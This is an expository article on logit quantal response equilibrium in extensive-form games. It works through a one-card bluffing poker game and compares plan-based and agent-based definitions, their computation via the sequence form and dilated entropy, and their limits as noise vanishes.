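# Logit quantal response equilibrium in extensive-form games: definitions, computation and sensitivity to noise parameters

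## Game trees, hidden information and noisy best response

Logit quantal response equilibrium is a solution concept in game theory for players who respond to incentives imperfectly. Each player chooses better actions more often than worse ones, gives every action some positive probability, and holds correct beliefs about the probabilities of the other players' actions. A parameter called precision sets how closely choices follow payoffs. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, built the concept from standard statistical models of choice and fitted it to data from a range of experiments. Economists still use it mainly to describe how people play in the laboratory. Computer scientists adopted it because the equilibrium changes smoothly with the payoffs, so gradient methods can infer payoffs from observed play.

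The original definition applies to games written as a table, in which each player picks one row or column. Poker, bargaining and most security problems need a richer description because they unfold over several moves, with some facts hidden from some players.

### A one-card bluffing game

An extensive-form game is a tree. Play starts at the root and follows one branch at each node until it reaches a leaf, where every player receives a payoff. At every other node, either one player chooses the branch or chance determines it with fixed probabilities.

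A small poker game contains all of these parts. Chance deals player 1 a High or a Low card with equal probability. Player 1 looks at the card and then bets or folds. After a bet, player 2, who has not seen the card, calls or folds. Player 1 gets −1 for folding and +1 if player 2 folds. If player 2 calls, player 1 gets +2 with High and −2 with Low. The game is zero-sum. *Stripped-Down Poker* (Reiley, Urbancic and Walker, 2008) presents it as a classroom exercise in signalling and bluffing. Turocy (2016) notes in *Getting started with the computational analysis of games* that Myerson's 1991 textbook also has a version.

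An information set is a group of nodes that the player to move cannot tell apart. Player 1 has two, one for each card, and each contains a single node. Player 2 has one, which contains two nodes, "High, then bet" and "Low, then bet", so player 2 must call with the same probability at both. A behaviour strategy gives a probability distribution over actions at each of a player's information sets. Three numbers therefore describe any way of playing this game: p_H and p_L, the probabilities that player 1 bets with High and with Low, and q, the probability that player 2 calls.

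Nearly all the theory assumes perfect recall, which means that players never forget what they knew or did earlier. Von Stengel's *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form* states this as a condition on information sets: the same sequence of the player's own earlier moves must lead to every node in the set. The bluffing game satisfies this condition trivially because no player moves twice. A game would violate it if a player had to make a second decision without remembering whether they had first bet or checked.

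### Plans and sequences

Any game tree can be turned into a table by listing whole plans. A plan for player 1 names an action for each card, which makes four plans; player 2 has two. Averaging over the deal gives player 1's payoffs:

| Player 1's plan | Player 2 calls | Player 2 folds |
|---|---|---|
| Bet with High, bet with Low | 0 | 1 |
| Bet with High, fold with Low | 1/2 | 0 |
| Fold with High, bet with Low | −3/2 | 0 |
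| Fold with both | −1 | −1 |

This is the normal form. The reduced normal form omits instructions for information sets that the plan itself rules out, such as what to do on the third move after quitting on the first. No plan in the bluffing game rules out an information set, so its two tables are the same. In one of von Stengel's examples, the reduction shrinks the table from 8 rows and 16 columns to 6 rows and 6 columns.

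The saving is rarely enough, because the number of plans multiplies across parallel information sets. If the deck had n different ranks, player 1 would need an instruction for each and would have 2ⁿ plans. *What Game Are We Playing?* (Ling, Fang and Kolter, 2018) reports 2²⁶ plans per player, about 67 million, for a one-card poker game.

The sequence form avoids the explosion. It lists, for each player, the sequences of that player's own actions that can occur along a path through the tree, including the empty sequence. Player 1 has five: the empty sequence, bet-High, fold-High, bet-Low and fold-Low. A realization plan x assigns to each sequence the probability that the player plays it, leaving aside what chance and the opponent do. The probabilities obey linear flow constraints, because whatever arrives at an information set has to leave it through one of the actions:

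x(empty) = 1

x(bet-High) + x(fold-High) = x(empty)

x(bet-Low) + x(fold-Low) = x(empty)

Player 2's realization plan y has y(call) + y(fold) = 1. With the chance probability of 1/2 multiplied into the payoffs, player 1 expects

x(bet-High)·[y(call) + ½y(fold)] + x(bet-Low)·[−y(call) + ½y(fold)] − ½x(fold-High) − ½x(fold-Low).

This is linear in each of x and y when the other is fixed. In general, the constraints are Ex = e and Fy = f, where the matrices E and F contain only 0, 1 and −1, and the expected payoff is xᵀAy for a sparse matrix A. Where a player moves several times in a row, the probability of a sequence is the product of its action probabilities, and dividing it by the probability of the sequence one step shorter recovers the behaviour strategy. The number of sequences is one more than the player's total number of actions (Hou, Cao and colleagues, 2026, *A Sequence-Form Path-Following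 Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria*), so a player with 26 two-way decisions has 53 sequences.

The two descriptions differ in size and also in redundancy, because different distributions over plans can have the same realization plan. Suppose one player 1 tosses a coin between "bet with both" and "fold with both", and another tosses a coin between the two remaining plans. Each bets half the time when holding High and half the time when holding Low, so no opponent could tell them apart. Their distributions over plans have no plan in common, yet their realization plans are identical. This redundancy is harmless for Nash equilibrium, because with perfect recall every distribution over plans has a behaviour strategy that gives the same probabilities throughout the tree. When players choose with noise, however, it matters whether the noise acts on plans or on actions.

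### What is rigid about Nash equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. In the bluffing game, Player 1 always bets with High, because betting earns 1 + q and folding earns −1. With Low, betting earns 1 − 3q, which equals the −1 from folding only when q = 2/3. When Player 2 faces a bet, the probability that Player 1 holds High is b = p_H/(p_H + p_L). Calling then earns 2 − 4b and folding earns −1, so Player 2 is indifferent when b = 3/4. Since p_H = 1, this gives p_L = 1/3.

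If player 1 never bet with Low, player 2 would fold to every bet, so player 1 would do better to bet with Low. If player 1 always bet with Low, player 2 would always call, so player 1 would do better to fold with Low. In the unique equilibrium, player 1 always bets with High and bets one time in three with Low, player 2 calls two times in three, and player 1 wins 1/3 on average. *Stripped-down poker*, a tutorial for the open-source equilibrium package Gambit, gets the same fractions using Gambit's exact solver.

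Each bluffing rate and calling rate here depends on indifference, which makes the prediction brittle. In equilibrium, player 1 folds High with probability zero, because folding it lowers player 1's expected payoff by 8/3 chips. A mistake that lowered the payoff by only a hundredth of a chip would also have probability zero, so one player making it once would contradict the theory.

The bluffing rate in Nash equilibrium can also jump, although most people would expect it to rise gradually as the loss from folding grows. Suppose player 1 loses f instead of 1 by folding, and player 2 collects f. Player 2 acts only after a bet, so f does not affect the bluffing rate that makes player 2 indifferent. That rate stays at exactly 1/3 as f rises from 1 towards 2, while the calling rate, (1 + f)/3, increases. Once f passes 2, folding is worse than getting caught, so Low always bets and the bluffing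 rate jumps from 1/3 to 1. At f = 2 exactly, every bluffing rate from 1/3 to 1 belongs to some equilibrium.

Many ordinary games have several equilibria, whereas multiplicity at a single value of f is a curiosity. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, discuss a battle-of-the-sexes game in which the players earn nothing if they choose the same action. If they choose different actions, the player who chooses D2 earns 6 and the other earns 2. The game has one equilibrium favouring each player and a third in which each chooses D2 with probability 3/4. Stricter definitions rule out some equilibria but can leave more than one. Hou and colleagues point out that this is true even of normal-form perfection, which requires an equilibrium to survive small mistakes by the opponents.

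Ling and colleagues drop Nash equilibrium when learning payoffs from data because of these same three defects: it leaves some actions unplayed, it need not be unique, and it is discontinuous in the payoff matrix. Their motive is partly technical, since a gradient-based algorithm cannot cross a discontinuity.

The behavioural case rests on experiments. In the battle of the sexes described above, subjects matched at random without communication chose D1, the less favoured action, 37% of the time, against 25% in the symmetric Nash equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma, where defection is always better and Nash equilibrium therefore excludes cooperation, 20 to 25% of choices in the last half of the pairings were cooperative. Goeree and colleagues show that the noisy equilibrium comes close to both figures with the same precision, 0.4. This is encouraging but a weak test, because any cooperation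 rate below one half fits the prisoner's dilemma at some precision, so only the agreement between the two games is evidence for the model. They also warn that there is no general reason to expect a precision from one experiment to suit another.

Selten had already used small trembles to rule out implausible equilibria, and Harsanyi had shown in 1973 that mixed strategies can arise from private disturbances to payoffs. In both cases the disturbance shrinks to zero in the limit. In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) write that quantal response equilibrium differs by keeping the noise and making the probability of a mistake depend on how much payoff the player loses by making it.

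### The logit rule, derived twice

A quantal response is a rule that turns expected payoffs into choice probabilities, with better actions more likely. A simple candidate comes from the psychologist Duncan Luce, whose work concerned subjects judging which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. Luce's rule gives each option a probability proportional to its strength. With payoffs in place of brightness it runs into trouble, because it has no meaning for negative payoffs (half the outcomes of a zero-sum game), and adding 10 to every payoff changes the probabilities although it changes nothing about the incentives. The logit rule puts the payoffs in an exponent and avoids both problems. For actions a with expected payoffs U(a),

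p(a) = exp(λU(a)) / Σ_b exp(λU(b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions and λ is the precision. Its inverse, τ = 1/λ, is the temperature.

One derivation starts from noise in the payoffs. Suppose that the player picks the action with the highest perceived payoff U(a) + τε(a), where the disturbances ε(a) are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is exp(−e^(−x)). Statisticians use it for the largest of many random quantities. Action a wins with disturbance x if every other disturbance ε(b) is below x + (U(a) − U(b))/τ. Multiplying the density of x by these probabilities gives

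e^(−x) · exp(−S·e^(−x)), with S = Σ_b exp((U(b) − U(a))/τ).

The integral of this expression over all x is 1/S, and multiplying the numerator and denominator by exp(U(a)/τ) gives the logit rule. With two actions, the derivation is shorter because the difference between two independent Gumbel variables has a logistic distribution. The probability of choosing the first action is then 1/(1 + exp(−λΔ)), where Δ is its payoff advantage. Normally distributed disturbances would give the probit rule, which has a similar shape but no comparably simple formula.

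The other derivation has no random payoffs in it. Let the player choose the probabilities p(a) directly, so as to maximise

Σ_a p(a)U(a) + τH(p), where H(p) = −Σ_a p(a) log p(a).

H is Shannon entropy, which is largest for uniform play and zero when one action is certain. Setting the derivative with respect to p(a) equal to a multiplier ν for the constraint Σp(a) = 1 gives U(a) − τ(log p(a) + 1) = ν. So p(a) is proportional to exp(U(a)/τ), which is the same rule as before. The objective is strictly concave, so it has only one maximum. Every action has positive probability there, because the slope of the entropy becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero. The maximum value is τ log Σ_b exp(U(b)/τ), a smoothed version of the highest payoff.

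The two derivations explain noisy play differently. In the first, players maximise exactly, but something the analyst cannot see shifts their payoffs. In the second, putting more probability on the best action takes effort; *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* (2010) equates the effort of computing a strategy with the information in it, which is the negative of its entropy. Both derivations lead to the same formula, so choice frequencies alone cannot distinguish them. The entropy version has proved more useful mathematically because it makes noisy play the solution of an optimisation problem.

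### Quantal response equilibrium in a payoff table

In a game the payoffs U(a) depend on what the others do, and they are choosing noisily too. Write σ_i(s) for the probability with which player i chooses plan s, and u_i(s, σ_−i) for the expected payoff of s against the other players' probabilities. A normal-form logit quantal response equilibrium is a set of probabilities satisfying, for every player i and every plan s,

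σ_i(s) = exp(λu_i(s, σ_−i)) / Σ_t exp(λu_i(t, σ_−i)).

The same σ appears on both sides, so the strategies that determine the payoffs on the right must equal the noisy best responses to those payoffs. This makes the players' beliefs correct. The right-hand side is a continuous map from the set of mixed strategies into itself, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, though there can be several. For two-player zero-sum games, however, Ling, Fang and Kolter (2019) note in *Large Scale Learning of Agent Rationality in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that the equilibrium is the unique solution of a min-max problem with an entropy term for each player.

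Applied to the four-by-two table of the bluffing game, the definition simplifies. Each plan's payoff is the sum of a High part and a Low part, so the probabilities of the four plans factor into separate choices for the two cards:

p_H = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(2 + q)/2))

p_L = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(2 − 3q)/2))

q = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(3p_L − p_H)/2))

The payoff differences carry a factor of one half because each card turns up half the time. Solving the three equations together gives:

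| Precision λ | High bets | Low bets | Player 2 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.786 | 0.526 | 0.598 |
| 3 | 0.982 | 0.490 | 0.675 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.389 | 0.697 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.338 | 0.671 |
| Nash | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

At zero precision, payoffs have no effect and every plan is equally likely. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that as precision grows without bound, every limit of quantal response equilibria is a Nash equilibrium. They also showed that in almost all games the logit version selects one Nash equilibrium. This equilibrium lies at the end of the principal branch, the curve of equilibria that starts at uniform play.

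As the probabilities move from one half to their Nash values, High learns to bet almost at once because folding is so costly, while Low's bluffing rate first rises and then falls slowly. The calling rate overshoots 2/3 before returning to it, because Low bluffs less than half the time only when bluffing earns less than folding, which requires player 2 to call more than two-thirds of the time.

The logit equilibrium also has no jump. At λ = 10, raising the cost of folding from 1.9 to 2.1 increases the bluffing rate from about 0.54 to about 0.65, whereas in Nash equilibrium the rate rises from 1/3 to 1. The two equilibria can still be far apart, because each player responds to the others' noise as well as to the payoffs, and these effects can reinforce one another. In some versions of the traveler's dilemma, a game in which two people each name a price and the lower price earns a bonus, the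 Nash equilibrium is at the bottom of the price range, while Goeree and colleagues report that the logit equilibrium puts nearly all its weight at the top.

All the figures in the table are for noise applied to whole plans. Applying the noise to each decision separately gives a different equilibrium in the same tree.

A serious objection to quantal response equilibrium, raised by Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok in 2008, is that it imposes no falsifiable restrictions, because with a free choice of noise distribution it can reproduce any behaviour in any normal-form game. Suppose one player chooses between two options worth 1 and 2. The better option has no disturbance. The worse one has 2 added to it with probability p, and otherwise has just enough subtracted to keep its average disturbance at zero. The player then takes the worse option with probability p, which can be arbitrarily close to 1.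 In their 2018 primer, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey accept the mathematics but reply that the result depends on disturbances that are distributed differently across options or correlated between them. With independent and identically distributed noise, the player always chooses the better of two options with probability above one half.

That reply seems right for the logit form, and the bluffing game supports it. At any positive precision, the equations above require High to bet more often than Low and player 2 to call more than half the time. They also rule out a population that bluffs on fewer than half its Low cards against opponents who call less than two-thirds of the time. Real players could easily violate these restrictions. But the objection does establish that the predictive content comes from the assumed noise, so a good fit is evidence about the noise and equilibrium assumptions jointly.

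### Units and notation

The exponent λU must be a pure number, so the precision λ is measured in inverse units of payoff. If the payoffs are in dollars, λ is "per dollar", and rewriting the same game in cents divides it by 100. Doubling all the stakes at a fixed λ has the same effect as doubling λ at the original stakes, whereas Nash equilibrium does not depend on the scale of the payoffs. One therefore cannot judge how careful a player is from a precision of 3 without knowing the payoffs, and comparing estimates across experiments requires a common unit. Adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs does not change the choice probabilities.

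Notation is even more confusing, because papers use λ for opposite things. In the 2018 primer and in the work of Hou and colleagues, λ is precision, so a large λ means play close to best response. The 2019 paper by Ling and colleagues divides payoffs by λ, so a large λ means random play and 1/λ measures rationality. Their 2018 paper fixes the parameter at 1, where the two conventions agree. The 2005 paper on regular equilibria writes μ for the error rate, which is a temperature, like λ in the 2019 paper. Signs also vary. Both papers by Ling, Fang and Kolter make the first player a minimiser, which puts a minus sign in that player's exponent, and the 2018 paper calls Σy log y entropy, though it is the negative of Shannon entropy.

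From here on, λ is precision and τ = 1/λ is temperature. Where temperature differs between information sets, τ_h is the temperature at information set h. In formulas from papers that use λ_h for temperature, τ_h replaces λ_h.

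## Noise over whole plans or noise at each decision

The logit figures given so far for the bluffing game assume that player 1 chooses once, before the deal, among four complete plans. Player 1 could equally look at the card first and then make a noisy choice between betting and folding. The literature has a definition of quantal response equilibrium for each case.

### What enters the logit rule

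A plan QRE of a game tree is a logit quantal response equilibrium of its reduced normal form, so each player chooses a plan with probability proportional to exp(u/τ), where u is the plan's expected payoff. In the random-payoff interpretation, the player draws one Gumbel disturbance per plan before the game starts, then carries out the plan whose expected payoff plus disturbance is highest.

To work out what this implies at a single information set h, let R(h) be the probability that chance and the other players allow play to reach h. Let g(h, a) be the sum of the payoffs at the leaves where action a at h was the player's last move, each weighted by the probability that chance and the others allow play to reach it. A plan's payoff is the sum of g(h, a) over the actions it prescribes, plus a constant. In the bluffing game, "bet with High, fold with Low" earns ½(1 + q) from the first instruction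 and −½ from the second, or q/2 in total.

The exponential of such a sum is a product with one factor per prescribed action. One can therefore add up the exponentials of all the plans from the bottom of the tree, summing over alternative actions and multiplying across parallel information sets, without ever listing a plan. Hou and colleagues set out this recursion. In logarithms it becomes

Q(h, a) = g(h, a) + Σ V(h′), summed over the player's next information sets h′ after a

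V(h) = τ log Σ_a exp(Q(h, a)/τ)

p(a | h) = exp(Q(h, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(h, b)/τ).

V(h) is a soft continuation value. It equals the expected payoff of the noisy choice at h plus τ times the entropy of that choice, so k equally good actions are worth their common payoff plus τ log k.

Q weights each payoff by the probability that chance and the other players' choices allow play to reach it. If h is the player's last decision, dividing Q by R(h) gives the player's ordinary expected payoff after arriving at h. To keep the exponent unchanged, the temperature must also be divided by R(h), so plan QRE makes the player choose at h as though the temperature were τ/R(h). For example, a player who will hold one of 52 equally likely cards chooses with each card at 52 times the nominal temperature.

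*Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1998) adds noise at each decision instead of over whole plans. Its agent quantal response equilibrium (agent QRE) is a quantal response equilibrium of the agent normal form, which Kuhn and Selten introduced. *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (2014) defines this form as giving every information set its own player, called an agent. The agents of one original player share that player's payoffs, but each has independent disturbances.

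Goeree and colleagues describe the payoffs to which these agents respond. For each available action, an agent works out the expected payoff from that point on, given the noisy choices that all players, including the agent's own later selves, will make further down the tree. In symbols,

U(h, a) = [g(h, a) + Σ R(h′)W(h′)] / R(h)

W(h) = Σ_a p(a | h)U(h, a)

p(a | h) = exp(U(h, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(U(h, b)/τ).

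Two things have changed. Payoffs are now conditional on arrival, and W is an ordinary expected value with no entropy term.

The phrase "agent normal form" can mislead on the first point. In a literal payoff table for the agents, the entry for an action would be the expected payoff of the whole game, so the probability of reaching the information set would multiply the payoff difference between any two actions. Using those differences in the logit rule would bring back reach weighting, and the weight would now include the player's own earlier choices. Agent QRE instead uses expected payoffs conditional on reaching the information set. Without this conditioning, the theorem about its limits, discussed below, would fail.

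Regularised learning, the branch of reinforcement learning that rewards an agent for the entropy of its choices as well as for its payoffs, uses a third combination of weighting and continuation value. It conditions payoffs on arrival, as agent QRE does, but replaces W(h) with the soft continuation value τ log Σ_a exp(U(h, a)/τ). The resulting strategies are often called quantal response equilibria too, so a reader reproducing a published figure has to check both the weighting and the continuation value.

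Soft and expected values differ in whether the disturbances count as part of the payoff. If a player draws mean-zero Gumbel disturbances at a later decision and counts them as real gains, that decision is worth the expected maximum of the disturbed payoffs, which equals the soft value. If the disturbances are mistakes, only the true payoffs count and the later decision is worth W(h). In agent QRE the disturbances are mistakes, so a player values a later decision less because they expect to err there.

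### Splitting a move in two

In the smallest game that separates soft from expected values, a single player chooses Out, or chooses In and then Left or Right, and all three endings pay the same. The reduced normal form has three plans, so plan QRE gives Out a probability of 1/3. In agent QRE, the first agent sees two actions with equal expected payoffs and chooses Out with probability 1/2. The regularised variant gives 1/3, because the soft value adds τ log 2 to the payoff of In, where τ is the temperature, and this doubles In's weight. All three probabilities are the same at every temperature.

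The first calculation depends on using the reduced normal form. In the full normal form, each plan specifies a choice after In even if the player chooses Out, so there are four plans: Out-Left, Out-Right, In-Left and In-Right. Logit choice over those four gives Out a probability of 1/2.

A solution concept is invariant if it gives the same outcome probabilities in any two trees that share a reduced normal form. Agent QRE is not invariant, because its probabilities can change when a player picks from three options in two steps instead of all at once, even though nothing real seems to depend on the difference. Suppose Out, Left and Right all pay the same. Out has probability 1/3 if the player sees all three together, 1/2 if the player first decides between Out and the rest, and 1/4 if the player first decides between Left and the rest. The probabilities can also change when payoffs differ.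 If Out and Left pay 1 and Right pays 0, then at τ = 1 Out has probability 0.42 when the player sees all three options together. It has probability 0.57 when the player first decides between Out and In (Left or Right), because the first agent allows for the chance that the second will choose Right by mistake.

McKelvey and Palfrey present agent QRE's contradiction of the invariance principle "in systematic ways" as a prediction, and they match the contradictions to some experimental findings on trees that the principle treats as equivalent. Their defence is reasonable, because whether a person faces one decision or two is a fact about their situation, and a theory of error may well depend on it. But the analyst then has to draw the tree that the player perceives, and the rules of a game do not always determine it.

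Plan QRE is invariant by construction because it depends only on the reduced normal form. It fails a stricter kind of invariance, which also requires that duplicating a plan, or adding one that only mixes existing plans, make no difference. In the one-player tree, In-Left and In-Right have identical payoffs, and merging them into one plan raises the probability of Out from 1/3 to 1/2. *Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (2010) lists quantal response equilibrium among the equilibrium notions that have framing effects, and discusses these effects using only two-player games in table form.

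The failure can be large. Suppose that after In the player sees one of ten equally likely signals before choosing Left or Right, still with all payoffs equal. Now 2¹⁰ plans begin with In, so plan QRE gives Out probability 1/1025. Agent QRE still gives it 1/2, and the regularised variant still gives it 1/3 because it weights each signal's entropy bonus by the probability of seeing that signal. In plan QRE, each of the ten information sets contributes a full τ log 2, however unlikely it is to be reached. Adding contingencies that almost never arise therefore makes the action that leads to them more attractive, which is hard to accept as a description of how people choose.

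### The bluffing game solved both ways

No player moves twice in the bluffing game, so continuation values play no part in it and only the weighting of payoffs matters. The plan QRE equations given earlier contain the differences (2 + q)/2 for High, (2 − 3q)/2 for Low and (3p_L − p_H)/2 for player 2. Conditioning on arrival removes the factor of one half for player 1, who has already seen the card. For player 2, facing a bet, the advantage of calling is 3 − 4b, where b is again the probability of High given a bet, p_H/(p_H + p_L). The agent QRE equations are therefore

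p_H = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(2 + q)))

p_L = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(2 − 3q)))

q = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(3 − 4b))).

| Precision λ | High bets: plan | High bets: agent | Low bets: plan | Low bets: agent | Calls: plan | Calls: agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.786 | 0.932 | 0.526 | 0.539 | 0.598 | 0.614 |
| 3 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.490 | 0.459 | 0.675 | 0.685 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.389 | 0.369 | 0.697 | 0.685 |
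| 100 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.338 | 0.336 | 0.671 | 0.669 |

At temperature 1, a player holding High folds 21% of the time in plan QRE and 7% of the time in agent QRE. The other two probabilities hardly differ between the two models, because a player holding Low is nearly indifferent between actions, and doubling a small payoff difference has little effect on choice probabilities.

Rescaling the precision does not make the two definitions equivalent. Setting λ = 2 in the plan version gives player 1 the same equations as the agent version at λ = 1, but the solution is 0.934, 0.514 and 0.648 because player 2's weight is R = (p_H + p_L)/2, which varies with how often player 1 bets and is not one half. In a larger tree, every information set has its own weight, which changes with the equilibrium. An estimate of λ under one definition therefore has no simple conversion to the other, even for the same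 game in the same currency.

Adding irrelevant detail to the deck can change plan QRE without changing agent QRE. Suppose the deck contains ten ranks that all count as High and ten that all count as Low. The payoffs are the same, but player 1 now reaches each information set with probability 1/20. In plan QRE at temperature 1, player 1 then bets only 53% of the time with a High card and 50% with a Low card, while player 2 calls 62% of the time. In agent QRE, these figures stay at 93.2%, 53.9% and 61.4%. Splitting a player's own move has the opposite effect, changing agent QRE but not plan QRE.

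Collecting the results shows how the two ingredients combine:

| Definition | Payoffs at an information set | Later decisions | Out, simple tree | Out, ten signals | High bets, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan QRE | Reach-weighted | Soft value | 1/3 | 1/1025 | 0.786 |
| Agent QRE | Conditional on arrival | Expected value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.932 |
| Regularised learning | Conditional on arrival | Soft value | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.932 |

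Agent QRE is the more natural of the two established definitions for describing how people play cards, because people look at their cards and then decide. The case for plan QRE is largely mathematical and relies on the following theorem.

### Plan QRE as an optimisation over sequences

In the reduced normal form, the logit response to fixed opponents maximises expected payoff plus τ times the entropy of the distribution over plans. That distribution can have millions of entries. Ling and colleagues proved in 2018 that a much smaller problem has the same solution. Let x be the player's realization plan and write x(h) for the probability that the player makes all the earlier moves leading to h. The dilated entropy of x is

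D(x) = Σ_h x(h) H(p(· | h)) = −Σ_h Σ_a x(a) log(x(a)/x(h)),

where H(p(· | h)) is the Shannon entropy of the choice at h, and x(a) is the probability of the sequence ending in action a at h. The theorem is that maximising expected payoff plus τD(x) over realization plans gives the same x as logit choice over reduced plans.

The proof first splits the large problem into choosing x and choosing a distribution over plans that produces x. Expected payoff depends on the distribution only through x, so for any given x the best distribution is the one with the highest entropy. It is enough to show that its entropy is D(x).

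Near the bottom of the tree, an action a may be followed by k parallel information sets after which the player never moves again. A continuation plan after a specifies one action at each of them, so it is a list of k random choices. The realization plan x fixes the probabilities of each choice separately, but not how the choices are correlated. The joint entropy of k random variables is at most the sum of their separate entropies, with equality only when they are independent. Making the choices independent leaves x, and hence the payoff, unchanged. The maximising distribution must therefore have independent choices, and its entropy after a is the sum of the k separate entropies.

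The next step up is the information set h that contains a. A plan from h onwards consists of an action and a continuation. By the chain rule, its entropy is the entropy of the action plus the average entropy of the continuation, with each action a weighted by p(a | h). The previous step expressed the continuation entropies as sums over the next information sets. Repeating both steps up to the root gives one term H(p(· | h)) for every information set, multiplied by the probabilities of the player's own earlier actions. The product of those probabilities is x(h), so the total is D(x), which completes the proof.

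In their induction, Ling and colleagues replace everything below an action in the tree with a single list of continuation plans. They show that this does not change the optimal realization plan, and repeat the step until only the reduced normal form remains.

The formula holds in both running examples. In the one-player tree, the uniform distribution over three plans has entropy log 3 ≈ 1.099. Dilated entropy gives the same value, H(1/3, 2/3) + (2/3) log 2 ≈ 0.637 + 0.462. Choosing Out half the time gives only 1.040. In the bluffing game, the two coin-tossing versions of player 1 described earlier each use two plans, so each has entropy log 2. Their shared realization plan also arises from choosing all four plans with equal probability, which has entropy log 4. With noise over plans, only the four-plan distribution can occur. Hou and colleagues prove that in any plan QRE, a plan's probability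 is exactly the product of the probabilities of the actions it calls for, so the realization plan determines the distribution over plans.

Solving the small problem backwards gives the recursion for plan QRE. At an information set h after which the player never moves again, the problem reduces to the payoff-plus-entropy problem that yields the logit rule, and its maximum is τ log Σ exp(g(h, a)/τ). This maximum becomes part of the payoff of the action leading to h, and the same calculation applies one level up.

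In a two-player zero-sum game, applying the theorem to both players turns plan QRE into a single min-max problem over realization plans. The objective is the expected payoff plus τ times the dilated entropy of the maximizing player's plan, minus τ times that of the minimizing player's plan. It is strictly concave in the maximizing player's plan and strictly convex in the minimizing player's plan, so the equilibrium is unique. Ling and colleagues state the result with τ fixed at 1, but the proof works for any positive τ. For their one-card poker game with n cards, this formulation replaces each player's 2²ⁿ plan probabilities with 4n sequence probabilities. Games with more players, or with payoffs that do not sum to zero, have no single min-max problem, but Hou and colleagues show that the equivalence still holds for each player separately. A plan QRE is therefore a Nash equilibrium of a modified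 game in which each player's payoff includes the dilated entropy of their own realization plan.

Agent QRE has no comparably simple objective. An early agent places no value on the randomness of later agents' choices, so the choices along a path do not jointly maximise a sum of payoff and entropy. When the opponents are fixed, the regularised variant does have such an objective, which is the one above with each entropy term multiplied by R(h) as well as x(h). Because R(h) depends on the opponents' strategies, the two players' entropy terms no longer separate in the min-max problem.

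Ling and colleagues say that their solution concept "differs slightly" from that of McKelvey and Palfrey. The difference already seems more than slight in the figures for High at temperature 1, and the two definitions can lead to opposite outcomes as the noise vanishes.

### What remains when the noise vanishes

The limits of plan QRE are Nash equilibria, but Nash equilibrium places few restrictions on behavior at information sets that play never reaches. Much of the theory of refinements concerns which restrictions to add there.

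A sequential equilibrium, defined by Kreps and Wilson, consists of a strategy for each player and a belief at each information set, which is a probability distribution over the set's nodes. Each player's strategy must be optimal from every information set onwards, given the beliefs there. The beliefs must also be consistent, which means that some sequence of strategies giving every action positive probability converges to the equilibrium strategies, and the beliefs calculated from that sequence by Bayes' rule converge to the equilibrium beliefs. The definition uses these nearby strategies because Bayes' rule cannot determine a belief at an information set that the equilibrium strategies reach with probability zero.

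*Computing sequential equilibria using agent quantal response equilibria* (Turocy 2010) states that the limit of any convergent sequence of agent QREs, as precision goes to infinity, is a sequential equilibrium, and uses this result to build an algorithm. At finite precision every action has positive probability, so, as Goeree and colleagues point out, Bayes' rule determines beliefs at every information set. The agent QREs therefore provide the sequence that consistency requires. To see why the limit is also optimal, suppose that action a at information set h is worse in the limit than action a′ by some amount δ > 0, conditional on reaching h. At high precision the gap exceeds δ/2, so the odds of a against a′ are below exp(−λδ/2), which goes to zero. Only optimal actions therefore keep positive probability in the limit. With perfect recall, a strategy that cannot be improved by a change at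 any single information set is optimal as a whole. *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* notes that Selten had already proved the corresponding result for games in which players must make small mistakes.

An extensive-form game can have several sequential equilibria. McKelvey and Palfrey show that in generic games the logit version of agent QRE selects just one.

The last step of the argument fails for plan QRE because the exponent is λR(h)δ, and R(h) can shrink faster than λ grows. If λR(h) goes to zero, play at h becomes uniform in the limit, however much a mistake would reduce the payoff of a player who had reached h.

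A game with two moves shows the damage. Player 1 chooses Stop, which gives both players 0, or Continue. After Continue, player 2 chooses Good, which gives each player 1, or Bad, which gives player 1 −9 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 has every reason to choose Good, so the only sequential equilibrium is Continue followed by Good. Let c be the probability of Continue and d the probability of Good. In plan QRE

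c = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(10d − 9))), d = 1/(1 + exp(−λc)).

In agent QRE the first equation is the same and the second is d = 1/(1 + exp(−λ)).

| Precision λ | Continue: plan | Good: plan | Continue: agent | Good: agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.505 | 0.156 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 0.0003 | 0.500 | 0.405 | 0.881 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.991 | 0.993 |

The plan columns follow the principal branch. Player 1 rarely continues because player 2 might choose Bad. Player 2's choice therefore has almost no effect on player 2's expected payoff, so player 2 chooses Good and Bad with close to equal probability, which keeps Stop the better choice for player 1. In the limit, player 1 always stops and player 2 splits evenly between Good and Bad. From a precision of about 3.5 upwards, there are also plan QREs near Continue and Good, but they lie on a separate curve. The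 literal agent table discussed earlier would give the same plan columns because each player moves only once, which is why the theorem about limits needs payoffs conditional on arrival.

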